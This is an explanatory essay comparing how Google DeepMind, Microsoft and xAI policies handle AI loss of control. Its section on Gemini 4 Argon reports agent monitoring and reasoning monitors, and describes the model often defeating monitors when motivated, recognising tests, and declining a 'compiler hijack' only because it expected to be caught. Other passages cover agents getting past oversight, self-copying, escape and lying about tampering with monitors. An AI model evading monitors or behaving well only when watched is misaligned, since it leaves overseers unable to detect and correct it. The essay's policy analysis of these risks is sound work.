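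Google reasons that misalignment starts to matter at the tracked level and may become severe once models can also transform AI research. The Hugging Face attack fits this ranking, because the agents got past oversight but the known damage was limited. The ranking is less convincing for a stealthy model that is very good at hacking, because it might cause severe harm without doing any AI research. Google has a critical level for cyberattacks, but it designed that level for misuse by people and requires the accompanying safeguards only for releases outside the company.

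### What reaching a level triggers

Google's process runs roughly as follows.

1. Before a new frontier model first goes to outsiders, Google tests how close it is to each level. Testers give it tools and extra computing power to bring out its abilities. Google may skip this for a small release to trusted testers if it judges the remaining risk acceptable.
2. For critical levels, Google also sets an alert threshold slightly below the level itself. A model that crosses it prompts a closer assessment and a response plan. If the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, the plan may include changing the alert threshold.
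3. For a model that reaches a level, staff develop safeguards, such as monitoring and limits on what the model can access, and assess the remaining risk. At a critical level they must also write a safety case.
4. The "appropriate governance function" decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable before the model goes into external use or high-risk internal use.

High-risk internal use means work that could enable a severe threat, such as building Google's own security systems or automating AI research. Covering this use is a strength, because Christiano expects the danger to start with internal use. But Google defines internal deployment as releasing a model to employees for internal use, so a hacking test like the one OpenAI was running in July may not count.

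At the tracked level, Google periodically reassesses misalignment risk. If the risk from internal use is too high without new safeguards, it adds them, such as monitoring of the model's written reasoning. Google can instead accept the risk if it judges the model "very unlikely" to have the propensities that would make it dangerous. These propensities are hard to test because a model at this level is good at working out its circumstances and avoiding oversight. Google can also use evidence besides tests, including incidents in real use.

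Google requires safeguards against misalignment before deploying a model, but not before developing it further. A model that reached the automation level could stay in training without them if its weights were secure enough. Google may judge security adequate because it matches what other companies use for similar models, or decide that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. The company says its recommended security levels will work only if the whole field adopts them. This is a fair point about theft, since a thief can target the least protected company, but it is a poor reason to accept weak protection against a model's own attempts to escape, which better security at Google would help prevent whatever its competitors did.

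The framework does not explicitly promise to stop training. Google writes that its assessments will often be partly subjective and that safeguards should be proportionate, "balancing safety with innovation". A strict reader could still infer that training would have to stop if a model's security were inadequate, because the model would not meet the conditions for further development.

### What Google found in Gemini 4 Argon

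Google's treatment of misalignment changed quickly between models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, from November 2025, still classed misalignment as an "exploratory area" outside the four main risk domains. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, from October 2026, has a long section headed "Loss of Control".

Google could not rule out that Argon, without safeguards, was approaching the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness, according to results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*. Google said the same about its critical levels for cyberattacks and biological weapons. The stealth finding is doubly uncertain because Google also defines the tracked level by what it cannot rule out. The finding is a reason for safeguards, but it does not show that Argon would try to undermine anyone's control.

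In response, Google built a platform for monitoring agents. Its monitors check the model's written reasoning and actions, and alert a dedicated response team. Google avoids training the model directly against these monitors, a precaution similar to OpenAI's.

Whether this is enough depends partly on how well the monitors work against Argon. Mowshowitz writes that the model's reasoning is readable by default, but that it can often defeat the monitoring when it has a motive to, though it then does worse on hard tasks. He also reports that Argon recognises tests much more often than earlier models, and that evidence on how much this affects the results is mixed. In one passage he quotes, the model decided against a "compiler hijack" because it would become a famous example of deceptive AI in a research paper. It apparently behaved well because it expected to be caught. One passage cannot show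 how common such reasoning is, but reasoning of this kind would give no protection if a model believed nobody was watching.

Google found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" in AI research, although some parts of the work were becoming automated while people remained involved. The next month, METR reported a speed-up at Anthropic. The two findings concern different companies and use different measures, so both could be right. Google bases its judgement partly on how fast its own research is going, arguing that nobody else is likely to put more effort into using its models for AI research. This reasoning is sensible, but outsiders cannot see most of the evidence.

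Argon's first users outside Google were trusted cyber defenders, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet*. Before giving everyone access, Google wanted to strengthen its safeguards against misuse and prompt injection, its monitoring for misalignment, and the sandboxes that contain the model. The monitoring and sandboxes bear directly on loss of control. The trusted defenders and Google's own teams were to get a version without the cyber guardrails. Restricting who can use the model addresses misuse but does not make the model less likely to misbehave.

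### Can anyone check Google's work?

Argon's safety report has 217 pages, a large improvement on 2025. In August 2025, British lawmakers accused Google of a "troubling breach of trust" over its late safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). They also complained that the short document Google had released contained nothing substantial about outside testing. Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute and other outside groups had tested the model.

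Readers cannot always check the conclusions of a long report. Mowshowitz often could not tell what Argon's scores meant, and he found that Google switched between earlier models in its comparisons, so that Argon always came out ahead. He also notes that developers increasingly run many tests and then make an overall judgement. He thinks this works in a company with a strong safety culture but fails completely in one that only wants to look safe. He considers the practical decisions of the three leading laboratories reasonable so far.

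Google makes only a weak commitment to inform governments. If a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety, the company "aims" to share relevant information with governments where that would help. This does not apply to a model that reaches only the tracked level, so the framework itself does not require Google to tell any government if it finds that such a model might undermine human control. As a signatory of the EU Code, Google has separate duties to report to the AI Office.

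### Suleyman's humanist superintelligence

Mustafa Suleyman announced Microsoft's superintelligence team in November 2025. In *Toward Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) argues for "domain-specific" systems that bring practical benefits, instead of a system that can improve itself endlessly for whatever purpose it eventually arrives at. He writes that AI must remain "unequivocally subordinate to humanity" forever. In the version on interest.co.nz, he also says he aims to avoid, "at all costs", an unbounded entity with total autonomy.

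On a podcast later that month, he defined superintelligence as AI that improves itself, sets its own goals and acts autonomously, and said people should treat it as an "anti-goal" (Storyboard18, *Microsoft AI Chief warns Superintelligence may become too powerful*, 2025). In December he told Bloomberg that Microsoft would not "continue to develop a system that has the potential to run away" (*Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence*, 2025). He thought this should be obvious but called it a novel position in the industry. OpenAI made a similar pledge almost a year later.

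Specialised systems could lower the risk. An AI that reads medical scans has little need for email, money or the ability to write software, so it would have fewer opportunities to escape control. But a system that excelled only at AI research could still start the process Christiano fears. Microsoft is also building broader systems, such as its language model MAI-2 Base.

His promise is also hard to apply. Almost any capable agent has some "potential" to run away, so on a literal reading Microsoft might have to stop very early. On a looser reading, it would stop only once a system had shown clear signs of escaping, which could be too late. Suleyman has named no test for deciding when to stop. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Will Halt Potential Rogue AI Systems, Says Microsoft AI Chief* adds that he called containment and alignment "red lines" for releasing superintelligent tools.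 Unlike a promise to stop development, a red line for release would still let Microsoft use such a system internally.

When Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) raised the possibility that Suleyman's approach would be more expensive or less efficient than that of less cautious rivals, he called it "a difficult one to manage". He did not say how far behind its rivals Microsoft would be willing to fall.

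### Microsoft's written rule

The written rule closest to Suleyman's pledge is Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework of February 2025. It came out ten months before the Bloomberg interview, so it cannot have been written to carry out the pledge. Under it, Microsoft tracks three kinds of ability: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive cyber operations; and advanced autonomy, which includes AI research. It rates the risk from low to critical. The company promises that if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate, it will pause development and deployment until safeguards have caught up. Executive officers or their delegates make the final decision.

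That is a stopping rule for both development and release, but it depends on the risk that remains after safeguards, while Suleyman's pledge depends on what the system could do. Suppose a model is capable of copying itself to other computers, but Microsoft keeps it on an isolated network that prevents this. Under the framework, Microsoft could judge the risk sufficiently mitigated and continue. Under the pledge, taken literally, it would stop, because the model still has the potential to run away.

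The framework is easier to apply than Suleyman's position because it sets out a procedure and specifies who decides. But it does not enforce his views that AI should be domain-specific and should not set its own goals. If he left the company or changed his mind, only the framework would still apply.

### xAI's honesty score

xAI names loss of control in its policy, as METR noted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In the August 2025 version of its Risk Management Framework, however, xAI did not give a precise definition of when people have lost control. It regarded particular scenarios as hard to pin down, and concentrated on tendencies that could make them more likely, mainly deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

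xAI's limit for release was a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, the test of lying under pressure that Meta also uses. This is slightly stricter than Meta's limit, but a model that lies in 49% of cases on the test would still pass. The limit predates xAI's 2026 models, and the company may have changed it since.

Honesty matters for control because a model that lies readily could hide a mistake or an escape attempt from people who rely on its account of its work. But MASK provides little evidence about the chance of a catastrophe, because it does not measure whether a model can disable its monitoring, copy itself or resist a shutdown. A perfectly honest model could do all of these and admit to them afterwards.

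An average also hides the cases that matter most. A model that lies in 2% of cases, all about whether it has tampered with its monitors, is more dangerous than one that lies in 40% of cases, all about a fictional employer's products, yet both would pass. A more honest model can also behave more harmfully. In Meta's tests, Muse Spark was more honest than Claude Opus 4.6 but took harmful actions far more often.

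A fixed score also doesn't account for a model's ability. A rate of lying that is a nuisance in a weak chatbot is a serious danger in an agent that runs a company's security systems. A better rule would require more honesty as a model became more capable and gained more access, and combine the score with tests of evasion.

Failing to meet the limit would have blocked only a release. xAI also wrote that it would temporarily shut down a system if keeping it running materially and unjustifiably raised the likelihood of a catastrophe. This condition addresses the danger more directly than the honesty score does, but xAI gave no measure for deciding when the likelihood had risen that far. The score's one clear advantage is that the MASK test is public, so researchers with access to a released Grok model can run it themselves.

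### The three positions side by side

| | Google DeepMind, framework of April 2026 | Microsoft, framework of February 2025 and Suleyman's pledge | xAI, framework of August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is ruled out | External or high-risk internal use while the remaining risk is unacceptable | In the framework, continuing with a risk Microsoft cannot sufficiently mitigate. In the pledge, developing a system that could "run away" | Release of a model that lies in half or more of the MASK cases |
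| What triggers action | Stealth and situational awareness, or the acceleration or automation of AI research | In the framework, a high or critical risk rating. In the pledge, no stated test | The MASK score, or a materially higher likelihood of catastrophe from a running system |
| Who decides | An unnamed "governance function" inside Google | Executive officers or their delegates | xAI |
| Can outsiders check? | Partly, through safety reports and outside tests, but not the internal research data | The framework partly, through the EU's AI Office. The pledge, no | The score yes, for released models. The likelihood of catastrophe, no |
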